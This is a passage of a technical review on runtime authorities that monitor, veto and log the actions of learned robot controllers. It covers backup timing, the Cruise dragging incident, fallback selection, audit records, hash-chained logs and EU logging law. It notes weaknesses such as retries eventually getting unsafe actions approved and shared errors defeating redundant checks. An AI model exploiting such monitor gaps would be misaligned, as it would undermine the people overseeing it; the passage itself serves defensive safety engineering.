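|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | Continue | Continue |
| 0.68 m | Continue | Continue |
| 0.56 m | Continue | Switch, and stop 5 cm from the truck |
| 0.44 m | Switch, and hit the truck at 0.47 m/s | |

The monitor has to determine whether the backup could still stop the robot at the next check, so the right threshold is 0.51 + 0.12, or 0.63 m, assuming constant speed. If the model could accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² until the brakes act, the threshold would rise to 0.76 m. A monitor that checks less often has to interrupt the model earlier. If it checked only once per action chunk, every half second, the threshold would be 1.11 m at constant speed.

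#### Regions of recovery

For a more complicated machine, engineers estimate the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can reliably return the machine to a stable condition. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum with a mathematical method that always gives a region smaller than the true one. This keeps the error on the safe side, but it also blocks some actions that would have been safe. Their rover was too hard to describe with equations, so they used a simpler set of limits, which can cover speed, position and distance from obstacles.

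The neural network and the safety functions ran in two isolated virtual machines on one chip, so the monitor could also switch to the backup when the network's output arrived late. A failure of the chip could still disable both.

Having several backups is one way to interrupt less often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that constructs the safe region for the robot's present context while the robot runs, and can switch between trusted controllers during a recovery. The system stayed safe in tests with injected faults. A warehouse robot with a backup that can swerve as well as brake could approach the truck more closely, but only with evidence that the space beside the truck is empty.

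#### Handing control back

If the monitor returns control as soon as the robot is barely safe, the model may repeat the same approach, and control will switch back and forth between the model and the backup. Engineers can set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, which is called hysteresis. The robot may still make no progress. For example, if the model moves it 0.3 m further from its goal before each switch and the backup moves it only 0.2 m back, the robot ends each cycle 0.1 m further away.

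*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) treats such a loss as a debt that the recovery must make up before the learned controller can resume control. Under stated conditions, the paper proves that the robot reaches its goal after a finite number of switches. It also describes 24 trials of the method on a 6,000 kg robot, on asphalt and soft ground, with supervision every 50 ms.

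All of these schemes need a monitor with good information. According to Or, a monitor for a learned model may also have to judge whether the state estimate is current and coherent enough to support any action. A monitor relying on the old warehouse map would have left the model in control until the robot hit the crate.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and ran over her. Cruise filed documents that include a technical analysis it commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm. The table combines Exponent's times with Koopman's account of when the remote staff connected.

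| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds puts it in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
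| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent traced the second movement to the taxi's software mistaking the first impact for a side collision. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it moved the car to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to determine the type of collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car.

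A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, it would probably have had no reason to move.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The pullover was therefore a silent failure in Or's sense, except that the invalid action was the fallback. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump in traffic but dangerous with a person under the car, so deciding whether to pull over depended on the information that the taxi had wrong.

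Some evidence of the mistake was available. A camera on the left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly without classifying them. The taxi finally stopped because of the effect of her body on its wheels. Koopman notes that without this it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that the taxi should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff, since it had recently lost track of a pedestrian nearby. It waited only about a twentieth of a second, too short for the staff to intervene. Exponent similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

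Cruise recalled the software, which was on 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which was that the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Staying put after a collision requires much less knowledge than pulling over, because the car can do it without locating the person. A stationary car blocks traffic, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing roads and emergency crews, but a blocked lane is a minor problem when somebody may be under the car.

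### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for a person works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a day when the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

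Waymo gave no figures for the requests, the staff or the delays, but a hypothetical fleet shows how a power cut could overload such a system. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and five people each take a minute to answer a request. The staff receive 100 requests an hour and can handle 300. During a power cut, each car also meets six dark traffic signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one in five, which raises the total to 700 requests an hour.

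After half an hour, about 140 cars are waiting. The backlog stops growing at about 286 cars, and only because a waiting car does not reach another signal. By then a new request takes almost an hour to answer. There seemed to be plenty of staff on an ordinary day, when they were busy a third of the time, but one event made all the cars uncertain at the same time.

Doubling the staff would still leave about 71 cars waiting. If the cars sent requests at only one dark signal in twenty, the original five people could keep up. Waymo took the second approach and gave its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. But fewer requests give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The loss of protection depends on how often the staff disagreed with the car, which Waymo did not disclose.

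Stalled robotaxis can also block one another, as Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, observed. Staff might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

An authority should therefore check the queue before asking a person. With five people and one-minute answers, the queue moves forward every 12 seconds on average. A robot that can safely wait five minutes, including the minute for its own answer, can join behind at most 20 others. If the queue is longer, the robot needs a fallback that doesn't depend on an answer, and should start it while there is still room to carry it out.

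### Approving the fallback before the action

The last safe moment implies that the authority should choose a fallback before it approves the action, as in fail-safe motion planning. It can extend the worst-case check to do this. If *a* is the proposed action and *f* a prepared fallback, the additional rule is

allow *a* only if gᵢ(s′, *f*) ≤ 0 for every constraint i and every state s′ in U′

Here U′ is the set of states the robot might be in when the fallback takes effect, and each constraint must hold until the fallback is complete. In Or's notation, the fallback entry may be empty when the authority authorises an action. That may be acceptable in a record, but the robot still needs a fallback ready in case the authority interrupts the action halfway.

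The fallback also needs evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot could either brake or reverse out of the aisle, and its last clear view behind was two seconds ago. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could have moved 3.2 m since then. Braking depends only on the floor immediately ahead, so it is the better choice unless the robot gets a new view. Or makes the related point that an uncertainty estimate can warn that something may be wrong but does not identify the correct fallback. When the evidence is poor, the authority should prefer the fallback that needs the least evidence.

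The authority also has to confirm that the robot can carry out the fallback, which may require a recent brake test or, for a drone, enough charge to fly home. The fallback has to be loaded and ready, since a robot 0.56 m from a truck has no time to plan a manoeuvre. The right fallback also depends on where the robot is. Stopping is usually fine in an aisle but not in front of a fire exit, so the authority might let the robot enter the exit area only if it can also get out again.

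A fallback can fail too, so it may need its own fallback. This chain can end at a condition the robot can maintain without further decisions, such as being parked with its brakes on, resting on the ground for a drone, or kneeling for a walking robot. If the robot is holding a heavy box, the chain is not complete until the box is on a surface.

### Starting again after an interruption

An interrupted action may have had part or all of its intended effect. Suppose a robot is putting a cup in a cabinet when it loses its camera image. If it repeats the action, it may push a second cup into the first. If it assumes success and closes the door, it may break the cup.

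*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the outcome marked as unresolved until the robot has suitable evidence. The robot may look again or stop, but it may repeat the action only if the evidence shows that the first attempt failed and the rules for that action permit another. Reopening a cabinet door that has since closed counts as a repair rather than a repetition, because the task needs the door open. In simulated household tests, the system completed all three repairs that the tasks required and made no improper repetitions when evidence stayed missing.

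Li and colleagues also describe a stricter rule in the documentation of ROSClaw, a software runtime for robots. If the runtime restarts after a physical action was interrupted, it keeps the outcome marked as unknown, does not repeat the action and requests an emergency stop. An operator must then review the case before the robot can resume. This is a good default when the robot may have hurt somebody, but a site that applied it to every minor failure, such as a dropped cup, would soon have a backlog of cases for operators to review.

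## What must be recorded about each action?

For every decision, an audit record stores what the model proposed, what evidence the authority had and why it allowed, altered or refused the action. An operator needs this information to review an interrupted action. Because every silent failure begins with an approved action, approvals need records at least as much as refusals do.

Or proposes a minimal record with nine fields: the six entries of the authorisation event, the observation context, the timing and an audit trace. The table fills them in for the run to the pallet, assuming the authority approved the run and the robot hit the crate.

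| Field | Entry for the run | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Observation context | The order, the camera and laser data up to 14:02:10.10, the robot's number | What information was available |
| Proposed action | Straight down aisle 7 at 1.2 m/s | What the model wanted, before any change |
| State estimate | Robot's position, and a map with free floor ahead | What the decision depended on |
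| State-validity evidence | Map 62 minutes old, sensors healthy, no fresh scan of the aisle | Whether the estimate deserved trust |
| Active constraints | No contact, at most 1.3 m/s, map no older than eight hours | Which rules the authority applied |
| Authorisation decision | Authorise | What the authority decided |
| Fallback or modification | Brake to a stop | What would have replaced the action |
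| Timing evidence | Proposal at 10.12 s, decision at 10.15 s, last moment to withhold the command at 10.22 s | Whether the decision came in time |
| Audit trace | Versions of the software and rules, constraint numbers, a reason code, pointers to the stored data | How to find and repeat the check |

The evidence field gives the map's age, and the constraints field shows that a limit of eight hours let the old map through.

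### Which part failed?

According to Or, without structured traces it is difficult to tell whether a failure came from perception, the model's reasoning, the authority's configuration, the controller or the environment. Several of these could cause the same damage, such as a dented crate, but would leave different records.

| Cause | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Perception fault | The crate is in the stored laser scan but missing from the state estimate |
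| Wrong rule | The map's age is in the evidence, and the rule accepts it |
| Late decision | The decision is "block", but its time is after the last moment to withhold the command |
| Controller fault | The authority cut the speed to 0.5 m/s, but the wheels turned at 1.2 m/s |
| Change in the surroundings | A fresh scan shows a clear aisle, and the crate appears only in later scans |

The pallet run matches the second row. The authority applied its rule correctly, so retraining the model or buying a better laser would not fix the cause.

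An investigator could not identify the controller fault from Or's nine fields, because none of them contains the robot's measured movement after the decision. A useful record therefore needs a tenth field for that movement.

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification, suggests what to record. It is written for software agents, whose actions might be payments, but the problem is similar for robots. The software stores a record that an action is pending before sending it, then marks the outcome as executed, failed or indeterminate. A timeout or an error message is not enough to mark an action as failed, and after a restart a pending action with no outcome counts as indeterminate, much as in ROSClaw. On a robot, this would prevent a crash of the logging computer from making a half-finished grasp look as if it had never begun.

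Schrock's draft also prohibits the action if the software cannot store the pending record. This rule is harder to follow when the robot is already moving.

### Repeating the decision

A log line with a time and the word "authorised" shows that the authority approved the run, but not whether it should have. The best way to check is to run the authority again on the same inputs, so the record must include those inputs too.

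The record must include the exact versions of the software, the map and the rules. Suppose that after a collision, the site reduces the limit on a map's age from eight hours to ten minutes. If the record contains only the rule's name, the investigator will test the old run against the new limit. The authority will reject the run, and its original approval will look like a software fault.

Each record must also preserve the evidence as it was at the time of the action. If a record only points to "the current map", it no longer shows what the robot relied on once somebody adds a crate to that map. The site can keep one copy of each map version and put the version number in every record, which takes far less space than storing the map each time.

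Unsynchronised clocks can also mislead an investigator. If the authority's clock runs 80 ms behind the motor controller's, a refusal that arrives 50 ms too late will appear in the record as having arrived 30 ms early. The investigator would then suspect the controller of ignoring a valid refusal. The computers should synchronise their clocks, and the record should include the remaining error.

The authority applies fixed rules, so its part of the decision is repeatable. A model that starts from random noise may propose a different action on a second run, so the record must contain the proposed action itself. The investigator can then also change one input at a time. For example, rerunning the whole day's decisions with the ten-minute limit would show how many successful runs the new rule would have blocked.

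### Black boxes for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they called an "ethical black box". Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists what the robot version should store, including compressed camera images, sound, joint positions and the software's high-level decisions.

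*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of a robot data recorder into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each operational record includes the robot's time as well as the recorder's, in case the two clocks disagree. When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records.

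The draft has separate fields for the position the software commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached. An investigator needs to compare the two to find a controller fault. Another field holds a decision code with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". But all of these fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft and store none of them.

The default rates are also low for a runtime authority. The draft suggests one record of motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and one camera image every ten. The Cruise collision took 8.8 seconds from impact to final stop and would have produced four or five routine records. The recorder would probably have missed the twentieth of a second in which the taxi stood still before it moved again. Those rates may suit a slow companion robot, but a runtime authority should record every decision, even when decisions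 are close together.

### Records and explanations

The check that produces a decision also produces its reason code, at the same time. A language model asked afterwards why the robot drove down the aisle generates its answer from the question and whatever logs it receives. That answer is not a record of the decision, and it can be plausible even if the logs do not contain the cause. It may still help an investigator find the right entry, provided that the system stores it separately and labels it as written later.

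Winfield and colleagues want their black box to help answer the question "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that the robot's control system would then have to read its own black box, which breaks the rule that data flow only one way. A separate program that reads a copy would avoid the conflict.

Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues (2025), in *RobAuditor*, built a system that produces an audit trail for people and machines. They found little earlier work on audit trails for autonomous robots. Their robots test medical products for sterility, where quality standards require records of what happened and why. The robot sends its sensor data, movements and actions to RobAuditor, which stores them as an episode. Separate programs then check whether each action was feasible and whether it succeeded. They return a verdict, a confidence, an explanation and, after a failure, a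 recovery plan. On request, RobAuditor summarises the episode as a PDF for people and a JSON file for the robot.

In the main demonstration, a robot had to insert a transparent canister into a tight hole in a tray. Somebody moved the canister unexpectedly, and the grasp failed. The audit trail recorded the failure, and the robot followed the recovery plan and finished the insertion. Kenghagho and colleagues set up the system on three robot platforms but did not measure how complete or accurate its audit trails were.

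An accident investigator would worry that RobAuditor uses a simulation to fill in details the robot did not measure, such as whether a needle broke under the force of insertion. These details can be informative, but the audit trail has to separate simulated events from measured ones.

The published rule for combining the verdicts on an action's steps can also report a failure when every step passed. It multiplies the steps' probabilities of success and reports success if the product is above 0.5. If seven steps each succeed with a confidence of 0.9, the product is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the system reports a failure. The rule collects explanations only from steps whose verdict matches the overall one. No step matches in this case, so the failure would have no explanation.

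### Detecting changes to the record

After the collision, somebody could open the log and change the map's age from 62 minutes to 2. Engineers can make such a change detectable with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. A hash chain includes the previous fingerprint in each new one:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

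Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Changing the map's age in one record changes that record's fingerprint and all later fingerprints.

Someone who controls the whole file could change a record and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To guard against this, the robot can send its latest fingerprint once a minute to a computer that the site does not control. Changing any record more than a minute old would then create a mismatch. The authority can also sign its records with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that record, but anyone who stole the key could sign a forgery.

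The black box draft has weaker protection. Its checksum is non-cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage, but a person who altered a record could easily calculate a matching checksum.

An entry can be chained and signed and still be false. The record of the pallet run would pass every test, although its map lacked the crate. A chain reveals a record removed from the middle, but not one the software never wrote. An investigator can look for unwritten records by comparing the log with an independent source, such as data from the motor drive. If the wheels turned at 14:05 and no authorisation covers that minute, either the logging failed or a command bypassed the authority.

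### How much storage does this take?

The text of a record takes little storage. If the authority makes ten decisions a second and each record takes 2 kB, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 records, or 576 MB. A 32-byte fingerprint for each adds about 9 MB. A 100 kB camera image with every record would add 28.8 GB, fifty times as much as the records. Over a year of 250 shifts, one robot would produce 144 GB of records and 7.2 TB of images.

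Taking an image every ten seconds instead would need only 288 MB per shift, but at 1.2 m/s the robot travels 12 m between images. A better compromise is to keep every image from the last ten minutes, which takes 600 MB, and save them permanently whenever the authority refuses an action or the robot hits something.

That method would still lose the images from runs that succeeded by luck, since nothing visibly goes wrong in them. Saving the image from one approval in every thousand, chosen at random, would add only 29 MB per shift and let the site check whether its authority approves actions on poor evidence.

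### What European law requires

The European Union has two sets of rules that matter for robot records, and it changed how they fit together in July 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, for machinery generally | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, for autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
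| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| New machinery rules, still to be written in July 2026 | Requirements that reflect the AI Act's | Not yet fixed | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, sets its logging duties in an annex. Machines must also collect evidence of any intervention in their software, whether legitimate or not. The one-year duty is the closest to an audit record, but it may not cover a VLA model that stops learning before its sale, because it is unclear whether such a model counts as self-evolving. An authority that only adds to the certified safety functions might also fall outside the duty, because the wording covers systems that ensure a safety function.

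Both logs are kept "exclusively" to show authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The provisions do not give an injured worker a right to see the logs.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people biometrically at a distance. Article 19 sets the six-month period for keeping logs, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

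Article 12 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to most robots, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few of its provisions apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. If a robot also identifies people by their faces, Article 12 might still apply to that function from December 2027.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed until December 2027. According to IBF Solutions, the request included the five-year log. One reason was that the supporting standard, prEN 50742, was late. It deals with tracing logs and evidence collection, and iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) still lists it as a draft. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation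 (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 27 July 2026, includes no postponement. A separate amendment on digitalisation and common specifications had reached a compromise text at the Council of the European Union by June.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires a data storage system that records when the automation switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to settle whether the driver or the automation was in control, but they would not explain why the car took a particular path. IEEE 1616, a technical standard for vehicle crash recorders, dates from 2004 and was revised in 2021.

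None of these rules requires a record as detailed as Or's. After an accident, a company that stored only what the law requires may have the software's version number but not the age of the map.

### Privacy

A robot that stores what it sees and hears also records the people near it. Its images could show how long each worker in a warehouse takes for a break, or almost any part of people's private lives in a home. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) treats the privacy of black box data as an open research question, along with which data to record, how often and over what period.

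A site can reduce the problem by storing measurements instead of images. To check a separation distance, an investigator needs to know that a person was 2.1 m away and walking at 1.2 m/s, but not who the person was. But such a record contains only what the software recognised. The Cruise taxi's software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs without classifying them, so a log of classified objects would have left them out. Investigators generally need the original sensor data to find a perception fault.

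Keeping images briefly is therefore better than keeping none. The robot could encrypt its images and delete them after a day unless an incident occurs, and the site could require two people to approve any access. If the hash chain contains only each image's fingerprint and the image is in a separate file, the site can delete the file without breaking the chain.

### Safety or blame?

Another objection is that detailed records mainly help companies and courts assign blame. Workers who expect this may switch a recorder off or avoid reporting near misses, and a company may prefer to record as little as the law allows. The objection has some basis, because accountability is one of the stated purposes of the black box.

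Aviation has partly solved this by separating the two uses. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. A warehouse could similarly let its safety team use the records freely but require a formal decision before a manager uses them to discipline anyone. Most of the useful records would come from lucky runs anyway, where there is no injury to blame on anyone.

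The objection is strongest when the record covers some people's decisions and not others'. If it includes the name of the operator who approved a doubtful run in ten seconds, but not the manager who set the limit on the map's age, the operator will probably take the blame for both decisions. The record should therefore include every change to the rules, with the name of the person who made it and the reason.

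## How should the evidence be combined into one decision?

In Or's review the audit record is also a condition for acting. Or joins seven checks with a logical "and":

G = G_sem ∧ G_state ∧ G_phys ∧ G_time ∧ G_ops ∧ G_fallback ∧ G_audit

Each term is the yes-or-no result of one check. In order, the checks cover the meaning of the instruction, the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, the rules of the place, the fallback and the audit record. If a check produces a score, somebody has to choose the threshold for a yes. The authority may authorise the action only if all seven results are yes. If any result is no, it has to modify the action, block it, use a fallback or ask a person.

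### Why a veto suits hard limits

Averaging the scores can hide a low score on one check. Suppose that on the run to the pallet six checks score 1.0 and the state check scores 0.1, because the map is an hour old. The average is 0.87, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. The clear instruction and healthy motors raise the average, but they don't make it any less likely that there is a crate in the aisle.

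A higher threshold doesn't solve this. With seven equal weights, an action that completely fails one check can still score 6/7, or 0.857. A threshold of 0.86 would refuse any such action, but it would also refuse an action that scores 0.85 on every check.

Averaging makes sense within a single check. If a laser and a depth camera both measure the distance to a rack, averaging their readings gives a better estimate of that distance, provided their errors are independent. The authority can then compare the estimate with a hard limit.

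Even when each of the seven checks can veto an action, an unsafe action can pass them all. Suppose the warehouse robot needs 0.95 m to stop and its laser measures 1.00 m of clear floor, with a possible error of 0.10 m. A state check that tolerates errors up to 0.15 m passes, and so does a stopping check that uses the measured distance. But the clear floor may be only 0.90 m long. Subtracting the uncertainty from the clearance before comparing it with the stopping distance avoids this problem. This is a simple way to test the action in the worst plausible state. The state check therefore has to report the size of the possible error so that later checks can use it.

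### Which checks should block, slow or only warn?

Under Or's rule, G_audit fails if the authority cannot store a record, for example because its disk is full. The robot then has to stop, as it would for a crate in the aisle, even if every other check passes. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) takes the opposite position for software agents. Its audit layer records each decision without influencing it.

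Neither position suits a robot well. A site could run for months with a broken recorder if there were no veto, but a veto could let a full disk stop a household robot from putting down a hot pan. A small reserve of memory would solve most of the problem. At ten 2 kB records a second, 100 MB lasts 83 minutes, which is long enough to finish nearly any task. When the main disk fills up, the authority could warn the operator, let the robot finish its current task and refuse new ones until somebody has fixed the disk.

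The other checks also call for different responses. The table gives one reasonable set.

| Check | Usual response to a failure | When to block outright |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ask the person what they meant | The request is harmful or forbidden |
| State estimate | Look again, or slow down | The possible error exceeds what the action tolerates |
| Physical feasibility | Correct the command | No correction works |
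| Rules of the place | Slow to the local limit | The zone is closed |
| Timing | Repeat the check with fresh data | No time remains before the robot commits |
| Fallback | Choose an action that has one | The robot is at rest and safe where it is |
| Audit record | Warn, and use the reserve | The robot is about to start a new task |

The fallback row allows for a robot already in danger. A drone with a failing battery, for example, may have no good fallback left, but refusing every action would make it fall.

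Slowing the robot is often the most useful response, because stopping distance, contact force and the required distance from people all shrink as speed falls. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a runtime with a similarly graded response to obstacles. It measures the clearance before the robot's base moves, then blocks the movement if no direction is clear and otherwise limits it to the distance the clearance allows. Because the runtime enforces the limit, the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets a warning, which is a good reason to give the model firm limits and send warnings to people.

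### How false blocks add up

Every check that can veto an action will wrongly refuse some valid ones. Suppose each of seven checks wrongly refuses 1% of valid actions, and the mistakes are independent. A valid action then passes all seven with probability 0.99⁷, so the authority refuses about 6.8% of valid actions. If a task needs twenty approvals, only 24% of tasks finish without a wrongful refusal. For the authority to refuse only 1% of valid actions, each check could wrongly refuse only about one in 700.

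Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIER*, measured this effect on simulated sensor readings. Their gate approves a step in a handling task only if three scores pass: visual confidence, contact confidence and slip. They added random noise to the scores and tested the gate on 120 valid and 120 invalid situations. Based on their settings, the three checks should wrongly refuse about 23%, 16% and 11% of valid situations individually and about 42% together. In the test, the gate refused 57 of the 120 valid situations (48%) and approved 5 of the invalid ones. With the visual check alone, it refused only 31 valid situations but approved 97 invalid ones, so adding the other two checks also prevented many wrong approvals.

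Allowing the gate to take one new reading after a refusal reduced the number of valid situations it refused from 57 to 18. But wrong approvals rose from 5 to 7, because invalid situations also got a second chance to pass. If a gate wrongly approves 4% of invalid actions on each independent reading, it will approve almost 8% of them within two readings and about a third within ten. An authority should therefore limit the number of retries and count them per task, because a model that keeps retrying will eventually get a dangerous action approved.

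These numbers are based on invented noise, and real cameras and touch sensors may behave quite differently, but the direction of both effects follows from the arithmetic.

### When two checks share a mistake

Adding checks should also catch more hazards. If two checks each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both rely on the same old map and miss the same hazards, together they still miss 10%, and the second check only adds false blocks.

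Most real pairs of checks are only partly independent. Suppose each check misses 10% of hazards, half because of the shared map and half independently. Both checks then miss the same 5% of hazards because of the map and about 0.3% more by coincidence, for a total of about 5.3%. Improving either check without correcting the map can remove only the 0.3%, while a fresh scan that corrects the map could remove most of the 5%.

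Overlap between checks does, however, reduce false blocks. Seven checks that each wrongly refuse 1% of valid actions would together refuse 7% if their mistakes never coincided, but only 1% if they always did. A low rate of false blocks across many checks may therefore be a sign that the checks duplicate one another.

The *PIER* test included an extreme case of shared error, in which the researchers fed the gate reassuring scores for every situation. The gate approved all 120 invalid situations, with or without a second look. Some of the scores were half a second old, and a 100 ms age limit stopped all of those, including the 120 that belonged to valid situations. The limit did not stop false scores that were fresh.

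### Which check comes first, and how long may they take?

The order of the checks affects how long the authority takes to decide and what each check can rely on, though it does not change the result of a logical "and". The state check has to come before the checks on collisions, zones and stopping distance, because they all use the state estimate. The instruction check needs no position data, so it can run once, before the robot plans anything.

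Putting quick checks first saves time only on refusals, because an approved action has to pass every check. Suppose the state check takes 5 ms, the zone check 2 ms, the torque check 6 ms, the collision check 82 ms and storing the record 5 ms. In sequence, these steps take 100 ms. Running the zone, torque and collision checks at the same time reduces the total only to 92 ms, because the collision check alone takes 82 ms. The authority could therefore run the full set once per action chunk and only the quick checks on each command.

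Stopping at the first failure has a drawback too. If the authority reports only that the robot is too fast, the model may propose the same path at a lower speed, and the authority will then refuse it again because the aisle is closed. Reporting all the quick checks that failed avoids the second refusal.

The authority also has to restart its checks whenever an action is corrected, because a safety filter that looks for the nearest safe command might steer the robot around a crate and into a closed zone. The number of rounds of correction and checking needs a limit for the same reason retries do.

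The default determines what happens when the authority is late. If commands reach the motors unless the authority blocks them, an overloaded computer lets dangerous commands through. Or warns that a correct block is useless once the robot has committed to the motion. If the motors instead need approval for each command, an overloaded computer stops the robot. This default is safer, provided that every approved chunk ends in a state where the robot can wait.

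### How long an approval lasts

An approval depends on conditions that may change before the robot acts. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on software agents, ties each approval to one exact action in one exact state. In its example, an approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. The software checks the conditions again immediately before acting, and if any have changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

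A robot near people needs a much shorter time limit on its approval, and the authority can calculate that limit. For example, the arm that moves at 1.0 m/s has to keep 1.21 m from people. If somebody stands 1.50 m away, there is 0.29 m to spare. The person may walk towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, so the gap can close at 2.6 m/s, and the approval lasts 0.29/2.6, or about 0.11 seconds. If the person is 3 m away, approval for the same motion could last about 0.69 seconds.

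Instead of a timer, the authority can use a version number that increases whenever the stored picture of the world changes. *RegenHarness* (2026) does this with evidence about finished actions. If the evidence belongs to an older version of the state, the system rejects it rather than reinterpreting it under the new one. The same test would work for approvals, but on a busy site it could reject too many. If the map changes every ten seconds on average, 1% of approvals go out of date during a check that takes 0.1 s, and 39% do if the robot first spends five seconds planning. The authority can avoid most of these rejections by tracking only the facts that the action depends on, so that a crate appearing in aisle 12 does not cancel a run down aisle 7.

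A version number changes only when something updates the stored picture, so it cannot reveal a crate that no sensor has detected. *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (2026) therefore separates responsibility for approval from responsibility for safety at the moment of action. One component judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and an authorised component turns that judgement into a decision. A later, independent gate uses current conditions, such as a new obstacle or a worn actuator, to decide whether the robot acts or stops. The paper did not test this gate, which would have the hardest task on a real robot.

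### What to do when evidence is missing

A yes-or-no check is inadequate when the robot cannot observe what it needs to know, so Fernandez adds a third result, halting. If every required fact is available, the system executes the action when the rules permit it and denies it when they forbid it. If a required fact is missing or too uncertain, the system halts, looks for the missing information and tries again. Fernandez calls this reconstructive authority, because the system must rebuild its permission from current facts before each action instead of relying on an earlier approval.

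The difference between a denial and a halt is useful because the robot should respond differently. If a scan shows a crate in the aisle, the robot needs another route. If the scanner has not yet covered the aisle, the robot needs a scan. The all-checks rule extends to three results quite naturally:

- If any check is a no, the answer is no.
- If no check is a no but at least one is unknown, the answer is unknown.
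- If every check is a yes, the answer is yes.

A no on one check overrides an unknown on another, because resolving the unknown could not change the decision. For example, a robot doesn't need to scan an aisle that the site has closed.

Fernandez's larger claims are weaker than they look. The paper proves that no action goes ahead without valid authority, but this is true by construction because the program's only route to execution requires authority. The proof does not show that the list of required facts is complete. If nobody has listed a recent scan of the aisle as a requirement, the robot can meet every condition and still hit the crate. Fernandez accepts that the guarantee does not cover an incomplete list, and the paper contains no experiments that would show how often lists are incomplete.

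The paper also criticises systems that act under "acceptable risk", and argues that any uncertainty about a required fact, however small, must stop the action. But its own example sets a limit of 0.2, so a risk indicator with an uncertainty of 0.1 passes and one with 0.35 causes a halt. Somebody had to choose that limit, as in the systems the paper criticises.

The published program checks again for changes just before execution, but it reuses the snapshot of the world it took at the start of the loop. If a crate fell into the aisle in between, the check would miss it. A working version would have to take a new reading for this second check.

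The loop has no time limit either, although the paper mentions asking for help as an option. Fernandez admits that the system may halt indefinitely if the missing fact never becomes available, and argues that in safety-critical systems "halting is always preferable to acting without constructible authority". That may hold for a bank transfer, the paper's main example, but it does not hold for a drone in the air or an arm holding out a box while its motor is hot.

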